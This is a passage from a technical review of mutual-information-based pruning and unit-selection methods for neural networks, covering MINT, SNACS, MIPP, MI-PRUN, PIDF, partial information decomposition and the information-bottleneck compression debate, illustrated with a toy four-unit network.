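On VGG16 with CIFAR-10, MINT removed 83.4% of the parameters, and accuracy fell from 93.98% to 93.43%. On ResNet50 with ImageNet, it removed 49.6%, and accuracy fell from 76.13% to 71.05%. Ganesh and colleagues also made heatmaps with Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the image regions contributing to a class. In their ResNet56 examples, the highlighted regions shrank after pruning. A pruned and retrained network may therefore rely on different parts of the image than the original network does, which matters if its surviving units are used to explain the original.

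*Slimming Neural Networks Using Adaptive Connectivity Scores* (Ganesh, Blanchard and colleagues, 2020) introduces SNACS, a follow-up to MINT. SNACS keeps MINT's conditional score but replaces the estimator with one that ran at least 17 times faster in a test on one VGG16 layer. It also multiplies the information by a function of the weights, but this made very little difference. With the best function, exp(−w²/2), SNACS removed 84.46% of VGG16's parameters at an accuracy of at least 93.43%, compared with 84.02% when it ignored the weights. Oddly, this function gives larger weights lower scores.

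The more consequential change is how SNACS limits pruning in each layer. To set the limits, Ganesh and colleagues train a classifier to predict the true labels from a layer's activations and measure how its performance falls as they prune more of that layer. With these limits, SNACS removed 55.1% of ResNet50's parameters and kept 74.65% accuracy on ImageNet, removing more parameters than MINT with higher accuracy. A further rule protects filters with large outgoing weights, but on ResNet56 it raised the share removed only from 68.59% to 68.96%.

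MINT and SNACS prune very different layers of the same ResNet50, even though their information scores are closely related. Ganesh and colleagues attribute this difference to the limits on how much of each layer can be pruned; MINT's limits came from earlier work. Which links survive therefore depends heavily on these limits as well as on the information score.

*MPruner* (2024) criticizes MINT for considering only adjacent layers. Although its full title mentions mutual information, it compares layers with CKA, which instead measures how similar two sets of activations are.

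### Selecting from the output downwards

Fan and colleagues start by keeping every unit in the final layer, where each unit stands for a possible answer. In the layer below, they keep the K units with the most information about the final layer. They repeat this with those K units as the new target, down to the layer that represents the input words. MIPP also works backward from the final layer, but it removes units until the loss becomes too large, whereas Fan and colleagues decide in advance how many to keep.

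They build each set one unit at a time. If T is the set already kept in the layer above and S the set chosen so far, the next unit d is the one with the highest value of

I(d;T) − α I(d;S) + β I(d;S|T).

When β is zero, this is the penalty rule of Battiti and of Peng and colleagues. In tests on SQuAD, a question-answering dataset, α worked best at 0.4 and β had little effect, so Fan and colleagues suggest leaving out the third term to reduce computation.

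With those settings, the rule works well on the four-unit network when u is the target and K is 2. After choosing h1, it gives the copy h2 a score of 0.5 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.1 and h3 the full 0.5, so it chooses h3. If K is 3, it also chooses h2, even though h2 is a useless copy.

To make the calculation feasible, Fan and colleagues assume that activations follow a Gaussian distribution. The mutual information then depends only on correlations, and for two variables with correlation ρ it is −½ log₂(1 − ρ²). The measure therefore loses the sensitivity to nonlinear relationships that led Battiti to prefer mutual information to correlation.

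The method still worked well on translation. Fan and colleagues pruned a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, from 1.1 billion parameters to a quarter of that size. On English-to-French translation, its BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, fell from 43.3 to 42.4. Pruning by weight magnitude to the same size gave 41.7, and training a network of that size from scratch gave 41.8. At 3.2% of the original size, the information-based method scored 34.9, and pruning by weight magnitude scored 32.3.

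They also reset the least informative 60% of the units and trained them again, which raised the largest model's score from 43.3 to 43.9. This would be better evidence that the method had found the less useful units if they had also reset a random 60%.

### Whole layers of language models

Later work applies information scores to entire transformer layers, also called blocks. A block's output is its input plus an update:

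hᵢ₊₁ = hᵢ + Transformer(hᵢ).

Deleting a block therefore means passing its input straight to the next one. Two recent methods measure the information between successive layers but lead to opposite conclusions.

Rahman (2025), in *Strategic Fusion Optimizes Transformer Compression*, removes the layers that share the least information with the next layer. He tested this "flow-relevance" score, along with eleven other single scores and two combinations of them, on BERT, a language model from 2018. He approximates the shared information by the drop in the variance of one layer's activations when the next layer is known. Variance is in squared activation units, so rescaling a layer changes its score.

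Rahman tested the methods on nine text-classification datasets and compared the best accuracy each method reached at any stage of pruning. On four of them, flow relevance did worse than removing layers at random. A score that measured each layer's information about the correct label did better than random removal on seven datasets, tied on one and did worse on one. The strongest results came from a random forest that combined all twelve scores and was trained on the accuracy lost when each layer was missing.

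*MI-PRUN* applies the opposite rule and removes blocks whose input and output share the most information, on the grounds that such a block mostly copies its input. However, high mutual information only means that the input can be recovered from the output, not that the two are interchangeable. For example, a block that reversed the sign of every activation would preserve all the information, but deleting it would pass the wrong signs to the next block.

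Blocks that look unimportant one by one can matter together, so *MI-PRUN* also scores runs of consecutive blocks. A model with 32 blocks has 528 possible runs. To avoid measuring them all, the method

1. ranks single blocks and provisionally marks the least important ones for removal;
2. divides the marked blocks into consecutive runs;
3. looks for alternative runs of the same length among the marked blocks and the next candidates in the ranking, using the sum of the single-block scores as a rough guide;
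4. measures the most promising runs directly and picks the best combination that does not overlap;
5. repeats steps 2 to 4 until the choice stops changing.

When removing five blocks from Llama2-7B, the method first marked blocks 23, 24, 26, 27 and 28, then settled on 24 to 28. The search examines only some of the runs of blocks, so it cannot guarantee that this choice is globally optimal, although the paper describes it that way.

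The main experiments used four open models from 2023. The scores below are averages over ten language benchmarks. ShortGPT, an earlier method, removes blocks whose input and output point in similar directions.

| Model | Share removed | Unpruned | ShortGPT | MI-PRUN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 15.3% | 65.9 | 51.7 | 63.2 |
| Llama2-13B | 24.4% | 70.6 | 57.1 | 62.7 |
| Qwen-7B | 13.1% | 74.5 | 65.1 | 65.4 |
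| Qwen-14B | 15.6% | 76.9 | 66.1 | 73.6 |

*MI-PRUN* leads on all four models, though only barely on Qwen-7B. Some of the larger gaps depend heavily on one benchmark, WSC, which tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to. Several pruned models score exactly 63.46 or 36.54 on it. These add up to 100, so they are almost certainly the scores for always giving the same one of two answers. Without WSC, the lead on Qwen-14B falls from 7.6 points to 3.4. *MI-PRUN* also differs from ShortGPT in both its score and its search, so these results do not show how much of the gain comes from mutual information. The paper does not name the estimator it uses, which makes the score hard to check.

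*TELL-TALE* (2025) measures how much information a layer carries about the correct answer, instead of about the next layer. In several language models, this information drops sharply at certain layers, and removing the layers that the method selects raises the information at the next layer. *TELL-TALE* offers this as a reason why pruning sometimes improves accuracy. *MI-PRUN* would tend to keep a layer that discards a lot, because such a layer shares less information with its input.

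### A unit alone, given others, or in a set

The four-unit network shows how much depends on what a score holds fixed. The values below are bits about u.

| What the method measures | h1 | h2 | h3 | h4 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each unit alone | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | Both copies look useful |
| Each unit, given all the others | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Both copies look useless |
| Each unit, given the most favourable others | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Both copies look essential |
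| A whole set | – | – | – | – | h3 and either copy have all 1.5 bits |

The link values in NIF belong in the first row, as do Rahman's layer scores, which use layers in place of units. MINT and SNACS belong in the second row, and the unit scores of Venkatesh and colleagues belong in the third. Fan and colleagues' method falls between the first two rows because it compares each candidate only with the units already chosen. MIPP tests whole sets. *MI-PRUN* incorrectly lists both MIPP and MINT among methods that measure only pairs of units and ignore collective effects.

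Experiments on larger networks suggest that the difference matters in practice. In *Task Relevance Is Not Local Replaceability*, Safaai, Landau and colleagues (2026) studied three image classifiers trained on CIFAR-100. They compared a filter's information about the task with how easily other filters in the same layer could replace it. They measured task information by the correlation between the filter's activation and the network's margin in favour of the correct class, and replaceability by trying to reconstruct the filter from its neighbours.

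They then switched off 2,720 filters without retraining and tried to repair the damage by replacing each filter with a reconstruction from eight others. Where the damage was more than trivial, the reconstruction helped in 84% of cases and typically recovered about two-thirds of the loss. Among filters with similar task information, those that their neighbours could reconstruct well tended to recover more, with a rank correlation of 0.22. The remaining differences in task information had almost no correlation with recovery (−0.004).

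The same pattern held when Safaai and colleagues pruned many filters at once. The best score based on a filter's input signal and its overlap with its neighbours beat the best score based on task information by 7 to 10 percentage points on all three networks. But on VGG-16, keeping the filters with the largest weights beat both.

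## Redundant and jointly informative units

"The units a network needs" can refer to several lists. A set of units is sufficient if it has as much information about the target as the whole layer does. The lists for the four-unit network are as follows.

| Units that are | Target: next layer u | Target: output |
|---|---|---|
| in every sufficient set | h3 | h3 |
| in at least one smallest sufficient set | h1, h2, h3 | h1, h2, h3 |
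| informative alone | h1, h2, h3 | none |

Conditional mutual information provides a simple test for the top row. If a unit adds information when all the others are known, the others alone are not sufficient, so every sufficient set contains that unit. If it adds nothing, the others are sufficient without it. There is no equally simple test for the middle row, because it depends on which combinations of units can replace one another.

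A unit can also be informative alone without belonging to any smallest sufficient set. Suppose the layer had a fifth unit, h5, that was 1 only when A and C were both 1. It would have about 0.16 bit of information about u, because its value partly depends on A. But it could not replace h1 or h2, since it is 0 whenever C is 0, whatever A is, and it would add nothing to a set that already contained either of them.

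### Copies and XOR pairs

The copies h1 and h2 are a case of what Westphal and colleagues call perfect conditional redundancy in their work on TERC. For a target Y, it means that

H(Y | all but h1) = H(Y | all but h2) = H(Y | all) < H(Y | all but h1 and h2).

When u is the target, the first three entropies are 0 and the last is 1 bit, so we can remove either copy, but not both.

XOR is the opposite case, because h1 and h3 are informative about the output only as a pair. Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, compare this kind of synergy to an encrypted letter and a second letter with instructions for decrypting it. Two copies of the same unencrypted letter would be redundant.

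Synergy can also arise in settings less contrived than encryption. Wollstadt and colleagues give the example of a measurement corrupted by noise. The noise is independent of the quantity of interest, but someone who knows the noise can subtract it from the measurement. Similarly, a unit in a network that looks like pure noise could help the next layer remove noise from another unit's signal.

### Why the order of testing matters

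MIPP can handle copies and XOR pairs, but it works less well when redundant groups differ in size. Let X1, X2 and X3 be independent coin flips, and let X4 = 4·X1 + 2·X2 + X3, a number from 0 to 7 that encodes the same three bits. If the next layer depends on all three bits, the exact test gives two different answers.

| Order of testing | What happens | Units kept |
|---|---|---|
| X1, X2, X3, X4 | X4 has all three bits, so X1, X2 and X3 go | X4 |
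| X4, X1, X2, X3 | X1, X2 and X3 have all three bits, so X4 goes, and each of the others is then the only source of its bit | X1, X2, X3 |

Both results satisfy the next-layer criterion, but one has three times as many units as the other. X4 carries three bits by itself and the other units carry one bit each, so testing the least informative units first gives the smaller set.

Westphal and colleagues added sorting to MIPP for this reason, citing their earlier proof that TERC alone can keep unnecessary variables when redundant groups differ in size. The sorting order can therefore change the result, but the published descriptions of it are inconsistent. In the February 2025 version, the pseudocode and the passage introducing the sorting both specify descending mutual information, which would put X4 first and keep three units. The description of the practical procedure instead sorts units by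 how poorly each predicts the next layer alone, with the highest loss first. The appendix on pixels also goes "from least to most significant".

In the October 2024 version, Westphal and colleagues also write "descending order", but they explain that the purpose is to check the more informative units last, so they almost certainly intended to test the least informative units first. Anyone who followed the pseudocode's sorting order could end up with a larger set than necessary.

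If the mutual information values are exact, testing the least informative units for removal first always finds a single sufficient unit if there is one. Such a unit has the maximum possible information, so the procedure tests it after all the less informative units and removes those because the sufficient unit is still present.

There is no such guarantee when the smallest set has two or more units. Suppose two units, P and Q, replace X4. Q is a random number from 0 to 7, and P is the three bits of X1, X2 and X3 encrypted with Q as the key. Neither P nor Q is informative alone, so the test checks them first and removes both because X1, X2 and X3 are sufficient. That leaves three units when P and Q would have been enough. This time, testing the most informative units first would have found the smaller set.

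No simple sorting rule is likely to work in every case. Wollstadt and colleagues point out that finding the smallest set with the most information is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves every instance efficiently.

### Splitting information into parts

Partial information decomposition (PID), which Williams and Beer introduced in 2010, tries to measure redundancy and synergy separately. It splits the information that two sources X1 and X2 have about a target Y into four parts: information unique to X1 (U1), information unique to X2 (U2), redundant information that either source provides (R) and synergistic information that only the pair provides (S). The parts satisfy

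I(X1,X2;Y) = U1 + U2 + R + S,

I(X1;Y) = U1 + R,

I(X2;Y) = U2 + R.

*Gaussian Partial Information Decomposition* (2023) gives an example in which the target consists of three random bits, p, q and r. One source has p, q and the XOR of r with a random bit z, and the other has q and z. The bit p is unique to the first source, and q is redundant. The bit r is synergistic because recovering it requires both the XOR and z.

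Subtracting the third equation from the first gives I(X1;Y|X2) = U1 + S. Conditional mutual information therefore combines unique and synergistic information, while ordinary mutual information combines unique and redundant information. Wollstadt and colleagues stress that Shannon's quantities cannot separate the four parts because they provide only three independent equations.

For copies and XOR pairs, the equations determine every part as long as none can be negative. Once h2 is known, h1 adds no information about u, so U1 and S are zero and all 0.5 bit is redundant. Neither h1 nor h3 alone gives any information about the output, so U1, U2 and R are zero and the whole bit is synergistic.

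But for h1 and h3 with u as the target, the equations only give U1 + R = 0.5 and U1 + S = 1, so the redundancy R could be anything from 0 to 0.5 bit. Choosing a value requires a further definition, such as the BROJA measure used by Wollstadt and colleagues. It defines the unique information in X1 as the lowest value of I(X1;Y|X2) over all joint distributions that preserve each source's relationship to the target.

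In this case, the minimum is zero, because h1 and h3 can be made always equal without changing how either one relates to u. This is done by setting both to 0 or both to 1 with equal probability when u is (1,0). The BROJA measure therefore gives 0.5 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy. Yet h1 and h3 are independent coin flips and neither can replace the other, so redundancy in this sense does not mean that a unit is safe to prune.

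Other measures can give different answers. Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches to PID and find no consensus on which is best. An early dispute concerned a target that copies two independent bits. Williams and Beer's original measure assigns the two bits one bit of redundancy, which implies one bit of synergy and no unique information. Critics objected that independent bits should share no information, in which case each source has one unique bit and there is no synergy. No measure can have all the properties researchers want, because several of them are incompatible.

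The number of parts also makes a full decomposition infeasible for even a small layer. The information from two sources splits into 4 parts, from three into 18 and from four into 166, because redundancy can occur between groups of sources as well as between single ones.

Safaai and colleagues found the same gap between redundancy and replaceability in trained image classifiers. They first used a simple measure that defines the redundancy between two filters as the smaller of the amounts of task information each carries. For each filter, they averaged this over up to ten of the most informative other filters in the layer. The average had a correlation of 0.99 with the filter's own task information, which is almost inevitable given the definition, but only about 0.05 with the filter's overlap with its neighbours. The gap remained when they used the BROJA measure instead. The correlation with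 task information was between 0.81 and 0.88, and the correlation with overlap was about −0.2 on the two networks for which they report it.

They also found that exact or near copies occur mostly in early layers. Deeper in the network, reconstructing a filter tends to require a group of others. Synergy in groups of three filters, meaning the extra task information that appears only in such groups, also rises relative to pairs, from about 0.2–0.3 near the input to 0.4–0.55 near the output. Methods that compare units in pairs are therefore likely to miss more in the later layers.

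### Adding units by conditional information

Wollstadt and colleagues use partial information decomposition (PID) to define the relevance of a feature f as the unique information it provides about the target Y plus the synergistic information it provides with the features already chosen. This sum is the conditional mutual information I(f;Y|S), where S is the chosen set. Their method starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the feature with the highest value. A redundant feature scores low without a separate penalty like Battiti's β.

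With u as the target, h1, h2 and h3 tie at 0.5 bit, and the rule chooses one of them. If it chooses h1, h2's score drops to zero and h3's rises to one bit, so the rule adds h3 and stops. With the output as the target, every unit scores zero alone, so the rule has no basis for choosing a first unit. Battiti's rule has the same problem. Backward elimination, which TERC and MIPP use, avoids it.

### PIDF's three numbers

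Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Partial Information Decomposition for Data Interpretability and Feature Selection*, describe a method called PIDF that reports three numbers for each feature instead of one. Despite its name, it does not calculate the four parts of PID. It uses interaction information, the amount by which the information in a feature f and a set S together exceeds the sum of what they provide separately:

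II(f,S) = I(f,S;Y) − I(f;Y) − I(S;Y).

The three numbers are

- the feature's own information, I(f;Y);
- its synergy, the highest value of II(f,S) over all sets S of other features;
- its redundancy, the synergy minus the value of II(f,S) when S contains all the other features.

The most a feature can add to any set is its own information plus its synergy. Subtracting the redundancy from this sum gives what the feature adds when all the other features are known. For the four-unit network with u as the target, the values in bits are as follows.

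| Unit | Alone | Synergy | Redundancy | Added when all others are known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| h2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| h3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| h4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The full profile distinguishes h1, which is useful but replaceable, from h4, which is useless, while the last column alone does not. If the target were the output, h1, h2 and h3 would each have zero information alone and one bit of synergy, and their redundancies would stay the same.

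Searching every set S would take too long, so PIDF goes through the other features in order of how much information they share with f and discards those that reduce f's contribution. It estimates each quantity five times with neural networks and requires 95% confidence before it treats a feature as redundant. The number of steps grows with the square of the number of features.

This shortcut assumes that features do not combine synergistically to reproduce another feature. P and Q violate this assumption, because together they determine X1, X2 and X3, although neither alone has any information about them. PIDF's selection rule first keeps every feature that adds something when all the others are known. It then goes through the rest and keeps each one unless it shares information with a feature already selected. No two of P, Q, X1, X2 and X3 share any information, so the rule would keep all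 five. Taken literally, it would also keep h4, which shares no information with any other unit.

Westphal and colleagues compared PIDF with TERC and the method of Wollstadt and colleagues on eight synthetic datasets. PIDF did better than the other two, finding the intended features in all eight. The table shows how many features each method kept on three of these datasets.

| Target | Intended | PIDF | TERC | Wollstadt and colleagues |
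|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR of two bits | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| One feature, which is also the sum of two others | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Whether three bits are equal, with extra copies of one bit | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

On the second of these targets, TERC kept the two smaller features and discarded the one that was sufficient alone. This is an example of the order problem, which arises because TERC does not sort its variables. The dataset also violates PIDF's assumption, but PIDF still chose correctly because each smaller feature shares some information with the larger one.

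PIDF also gave plausible results on real data. In a dataset of Californian house prices, latitude and longitude were synergistic, because together they identify a location. In gene-expression data from people with and without breast cancer, the gene CDK6 was synergistic with several others. Westphal and colleagues suggest that this is because CDK6 becomes overactive in cancer and no longer tracks the genes it regulates, so predicting cancer requires looking at CDK6 and those genes together. In a laboratory culture of neurons recorded over 33 days, average redundancy rose and then fell, while synergy gradually increased. Westphal and colleagues attribute this to neurons forming connections at random and later losing connections with neurons they do not fire together with.

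These findings are harder to assess than those from synthetic data, because nobody knows the true amounts of redundancy and synergy. The values for the neurons are also tiny, on a scale from about a millionth to a thousandth of a nat (a nat is 1.44 bits). None of these experiments applied PIDF to the hidden units of a network.

### Reporting a set or a profile

The advantage of a set is that someone can test it directly, by removing all the other units and checking whether those that remain can still reconstruct the next layer. A profile for each unit does not always show which units work together. For example, if the target is the pair of bits A and B, one layer might have units A, A, B and B, and another might have A, A, B and the XOR of A and B. Every unit in both layers has one bit alone, no synergy and one bit of redundancy, but the last two units determine the target only in the second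 layer. PIDF also labels which features interact, which would help here.

Finding a set also takes less computation. MIPP needs one test per unit, or 512 for a layer of 512 filters, while a method whose steps grow with the square of the number of filters would need about 260,000. Full PID is even harder to compute for real activations. *Partial Information Decomposition via Normalizing Flows in Latent Gaussian Distributions* describes existing estimates as computationally intensive and inaccurate for continuous data with many dimensions.

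The drawback is that a single set doesn't show the alternatives. If a layer contains ten pairs of copies, and the next layer needs one unit from each pair, there are 1,024 smallest sufficient sets, and MIPP returns one of them. Someone who sees only h2 and h3 in the result cannot tell that h1 could replace h2 but nothing could replace h3. Two people who test the same network's units in different orders could also get different sets and wrongly conclude that they disagree about how the network works.

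A single score per unit does not solve this. Westphal and colleagues discuss a version of the X4 example in which X1, X2 and X3 are uninformative alone. Two existing scoring methods would give all four variables a score of 0.25. Westphal and colleagues argue that X4 should instead score as much as the other three combined, because it alone is as informative as they are together. That would better reflect X4's contribution, but it would not show that losing any one of the other three makes their group insufficient. The choice of score can also matter in real networks. In one ResNet-18 layer, Safaai and colleagues found that about 26% of the selected filters changed when they used a score that combined task information with replaceability instead of a one-dimensional ranking.

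Repeating the selection in random orders would recover some of what a single set leaves out. In the four-unit network, h3 would be kept in every run, h1 and h2 in about half the runs each, and h4 in none. However, how often a unit is kept would still not measure how much information it has. With X1 to X4, X4 would be kept in three-quarters of the runs, because the test removes it only when it is tested first. With seven single-bit units instead of three, and X4 holding all seven bits, X4 would be kept in seven-eighths of the runs.

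## What mutual information means in a deterministic network

The examples so far use coin flips, so the information in them is always finite. Activations in a trained network are usually real numbers, and each layer computes them from the previous layer without randomness. Shannon's mutual information is then usually either infinite or a constant that does not depend on the weights. A method that compared exact values could delete almost every unit in a network. MIPP avoids this because its loss comparison measures something other than Shannon's mutual information.

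### Why the values are infinite

For discrete activations, a layer's mutual information with the next layer is the next layer's entropy. Continuous activations need a more general definition, which *Minimal Achievable Sufficient Statistic Learning* (2019) applies to networks. One divides the range of each variable into a finite number of pieces, calculates the mutual information between the pieces, and takes the least upper bound of the results over all possible divisions.

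Suppose a unit is equally likely to have any value between 0 and 1, and the next layer copies it. Learning which half of the range the copy is in gives one bit of information about the unit, learning which quarter gives two bits, and learning which of 2ᵏ equal pieces gives k bits. Since k has no upper limit, the mutual information between the unit and its copy is infinite.

*Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle* (Amjad and Geiger, 2018) proves that if the inputs have a continuous distribution and the activation function is, for example, tanh (a smooth curve that levels off at −1 and 1), every hidden layer has infinite mutual information with the input for almost every choice of weights. By the data processing inequality, adjacent layers must then also have infinite mutual information with each other. ReLU is a partial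 exception. It maps all negative numbers to zero, so for some weights the activations are discrete and the mutual information is finite.

Infinite values make the next-layer criterion useless. Suppose a layer has two independent continuous units, x1 and x2, and the next layer copies both. The pair shares infinite information with the next layer, and so does x1 alone. The two sides of the criterion are equal, so it permits removing x2 even though x1 doesn't help reconstruct x2.

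Restricting the inputs to a finite dataset makes the mutual information finite, but it may not change as the network learns. If the dataset has n different images, each equally likely, a layer that gives every image a different pattern of activations has log₂ n bits of information about the input. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that with strictly increasing activation functions such as tanh, almost all weights produce such a layer, so the information stays at log₂ n whatever the network learns.

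### One unit can hold the whole input

Consider a unit s = A + √2·B, where A and B are the coin flips from the four-unit network.

| A | B | s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.414… |
| 1 | 1 | 2.414… |

The four values are all different, so s determines both bits. The same weights would work if A and B could be any whole numbers, because two different pairs could give the same s only if √2 were a ratio of whole numbers, which it isn't. With more inputs, almost any choice of real weights has the same effect. For example, such a weighted sum of the 784 pixels in an MNIST digit is a single number, but with unlimited precision it identifies the image.

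In a layer of 512 tanh units that reads such images through typical random weights, each unit alone identifies the image and therefore determines the next layer. The exact test would delete 511 units and keep whichever one it tested last. The result would be worthless as an explanation of what the network relies on, because any of the 512 units could be the one left.

Computers have limited precision, but enough for the problem to remain. On MNIST, MIPP records 20 batches of activations, which would come to 2,000 images if the batches are the same size as those used in training. 11 bits are enough to tell 2,000 images apart, and a standard 32-bit number can hold up to 32.

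*On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (Saxe, Bansal and colleagues, 2019) shows the effect in a small tanh network with 4,096 equally likely inputs, which have 12 bits of entropy. At the computer's full precision, the mutual information between the input and most layers stayed at 12 bits throughout training. It fell only in the smallest layers near the output, very late in training, when some activations were so close to −1 or 1 that the computer could no longer tell them apart.

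### Layers are not always injective

Westphal and colleagues argue for pruning from the output backwards partly because, they say, each layer is an injective function of its predecessor, meaning that it never gives two different inputs the same output. But a ReLU layer can easily give different inputs the same output, since relu(−1) and relu(−2) are both zero. In the four-unit network, (h1, h3) = (0,1) and (1,0) both give u = (1,0).

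The formula drawn from the injectivity claim, that adjacent layers share H(Xₗ), is still correct for discrete activations, because it requires only that the earlier layer determine the later one. If every layer were injective, each later layer would also determine the earlier one, so all layers would have equal entropy. That would contradict the argument for working backwards, which relies on entropy falling towards the output.

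Westphal and colleagues also say that TERC preserves information through a bijective function, so that the pruned layer can produce the next layer "and vice versa". The reverse can fail for the same reason, since u = (1,0) does not determine whether A or B was the 1.

### The dispute over the information plane

Many of these problems emerged in a debate about why deep networks work well on new data. In *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) treated each layer as a single variable T and plotted its information about the input X against its information about the correct label Y at each stage of training. They call this graph the information plane. Their approach builds on the information bottleneck, a principle that Tishby and others proposed in 1999. The aim is to find a T with the least information about X for a given amount about Y.

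Their network had tanh units and 12 binary inputs, which give the 4,096 patterns that Saxe and colleagues later used. They divided each activation's range into 30 equal bins so that the mutual information would be finite and could change. Information about the label rose quickly at first. Then, for most of the training, information about the input slowly fell. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby called this second phase compression and believed it was largely why the network didn't overfit.

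They also concluded that interpreting a single neuron is "practically meaningless", because very many different networks can do the same task almost equally well. This is a strong objection to claims about which neurons any network needs for the task, but a weaker one to an explanation of one trained network, whose weights are fixed and where deleting a particular neuron has a definite effect.

Saxe and colleagues reran the experiment with the original code and got the same two phases, but when they replaced tanh with ReLU, information about the input only increased. They argue that weights grow during training and push tanh activations towards −1 and 1, so more and more of them fall into the two end bins. In the extreme case, a unit whose activations once spread over many bins has about one bit of information left. ReLU activations have no upper limit, so growing weights don't push them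 into a top bin in the same way.

The most damaging result for the compression theory came from changing only the bins. When Saxe and colleagues spaced them evenly along the input to tanh instead of its output, which puts more bins near −1 and 1, compression disappeared from most layers of the same network. They also found that compression did not guarantee good performance on new data, since tanh networks trained on 30% of the data both compressed and overfitted.

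Goldfeld and colleagues worked out what binning had been measuring by studying networks with Gaussian noise added to the hidden units during both training and use. The noise makes the mutual information finite and dependent on the weights. Small amounts hardly affected the performance of convolutional networks for MNIST, which averaged 50 validation errors without noise and 51 with a noise standard deviation of 0.1. At 0.5, the average rose to 2,200.

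In these noisy networks, information about the input fell as activations for images of the same class became so similar that the noise blurred them together. Goldfeld and colleagues found the same clustering in ordinary networks, where the binned values tracked it. So the compression that Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby saw was a real change in how the activations were arranged, but the network had not lost Shannon information. *Information Plane Analysis for Dropout Neural Networks* (2023) and *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) also describe the picture from such estimates as geometric.

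Whether networks compress in general still depends on how one measures compression. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen confirm that different binning methods can support or contradict the theory. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) lists later reports of compression in ReLU networks, including VGG16 on CIFAR-10, and one study that found compression when the inputs contained information irrelevant to the task.

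Saxe and colleagues found something similar in a linear network trained on 30 relevant inputs and 70 irrelevant ones. The network's total information about the inputs showed no compression, but its information about the irrelevant inputs rose and then fell. This second measure is more useful for attribution because it shows which inputs the network was filtering out.

### What bins and noise change

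Binning activations or adding noise to them prevents a single unit from carrying all the information about the input. With 30 bins, one unit can carry at most log₂ 30 = 4.9 bits, so it cannot distinguish 4,096 inputs. Mutual information measured this way is closer to what people usually mean by a neuron's information, but it lacks two of the properties that made mutual information attractive.

Adding noise for the calculation makes mutual information depend on the scale of the activations. If a unit's activation is w times a standard Gaussian input and we add Gaussian noise with variance 1, the mutual information is ½ log₂(1 + w²), which is 0.5 bit for w = 1 and 3.3 bits for w = 10. The next weight can cancel this rescaling, so networks that compute the same function can have different amounts of measured information, as Saxe and colleagues show.

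Binning can also make a network appear to violate the data processing inequality, which states that processing a signal cannot add information about its source. Suppose a unit is 0 or 0.1 with equal probability, and the next layer multiplies it by ten. With bins 0.5 wide, starting at zero, both of the first unit's values fall into the same bin, so its measured information is zero. The next layer's values, 0 and 1, fall into different bins, so its measured information is one bit. The measured information increases because the next layer is computed from the original activation, while the calculation uses the binned one.

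Adding noise inside the network, as in the experiments of Goldfeld and colleagues, avoids this second problem because later layers actually receive the noisy values. But the result describes a noisy network. Anyone using it to explain an ordinary network has to show that the noise has not changed what the network relies on.

### The Generalized Information Bottleneck

The researchers behind MIPP have proposed another way to deal with infinite values. Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, which they revised in January 2026, replace information about the input with a measure based on synergy. Their objective is

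I(Z;Y) − (1/2βN) Σ [ I(X₋ᵢ;Q) + I(Xᵢ;Q) ],

where Z is the network's output, Y the correct answer, Xᵢ one of N inputs and X₋ᵢ all the others. Q combines Z and Y in a way that gives more weight to pairs that occur together more often than chance would predict. The sum, which they call the complexity term, is low if the answer depends on all the inputs together and neither one input nor the rest can provide it alone.

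For XOR with only A and B as inputs, the complexity term is zero. Adding C, which the network ignores, makes one term in the sum equal to one bit, because A and B still determine the answer when C is missing. With β set to 1, the complexity is then 1/6 bit. An irrelevant input therefore makes the network look more complex, even though it computes the same function.

Irrelevant inputs can also make the infinity appear again. Westphal and colleagues acknowledge that for a continuous output, the objective becomes infinity minus infinity if all the inputs but one are enough to determine that output. They take this to mean that the inputs do not work together synergistically, but a single ignored pixel is enough to cause it, even if all the other pixels are jointly essential.

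Their main experiments use bins, as the earlier studies did. The new measure showed compression with all five activation functions they tested, including ReLU, while the standard one showed it only with tanh. They also tested ResNets with 20 to 110 layers, after reducing each image to 50 components. The new measure showed compression at every depth, but separate fitting and compression phases began to appear only in networks with 56 or more layers. When they replaced the bins with either of two other estimators, they could no longer interpret the ResNet results, a weakness the original theory shared.

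The new objective also compares the network's inputs with its outputs and leaves out the hidden layers. Even if it explains how networks learn, it is not an alternative to the next-layer criterion.

### Information that a predictor can use

Amjad and Geiger point out that mutual information, even when finite, does not measure how easily a simple rule can recover the class from a network's output. For example, suppose two networks each map inputs from two classes to four clusters of points between 0 and 1. The first network puts one class below ½ and the other above. The second alternates the classes, so each half contains one cluster from each class. The mutual information between class and output is the same for both networks, because the clusters identify the class in either case. But checking only whether the output exceeds ½ gives one bit about the class in the first network and none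 in the second.

Xu and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, build this kind of limit into the definition. They start with a family V of allowed predictors, each of which assigns probabilities to the possible values of Y. Let H_V(Y|X) be the lowest average value of −log₂ p(y) that any member of V can achieve when it sees X, where p(y) is the probability it gave to the value that occurred. Let H_V(Y|∅) be the lowest average without X. The usable information is

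I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X).

If V contains every possible predictor, this quantity is Shannon's mutual information. If V is a smaller family, processing can increase the quantity. For example, let V be the logistic predictors and let the target be the output of the four-unit network. A logistic predictor takes a weighted sum of its inputs and converts it to a probability.

| Variables available | Shannon information about the output | Information usable by a logistic predictor |
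|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 bit | 0 |
| u1 and u2 | 1 bit | 1 bit |

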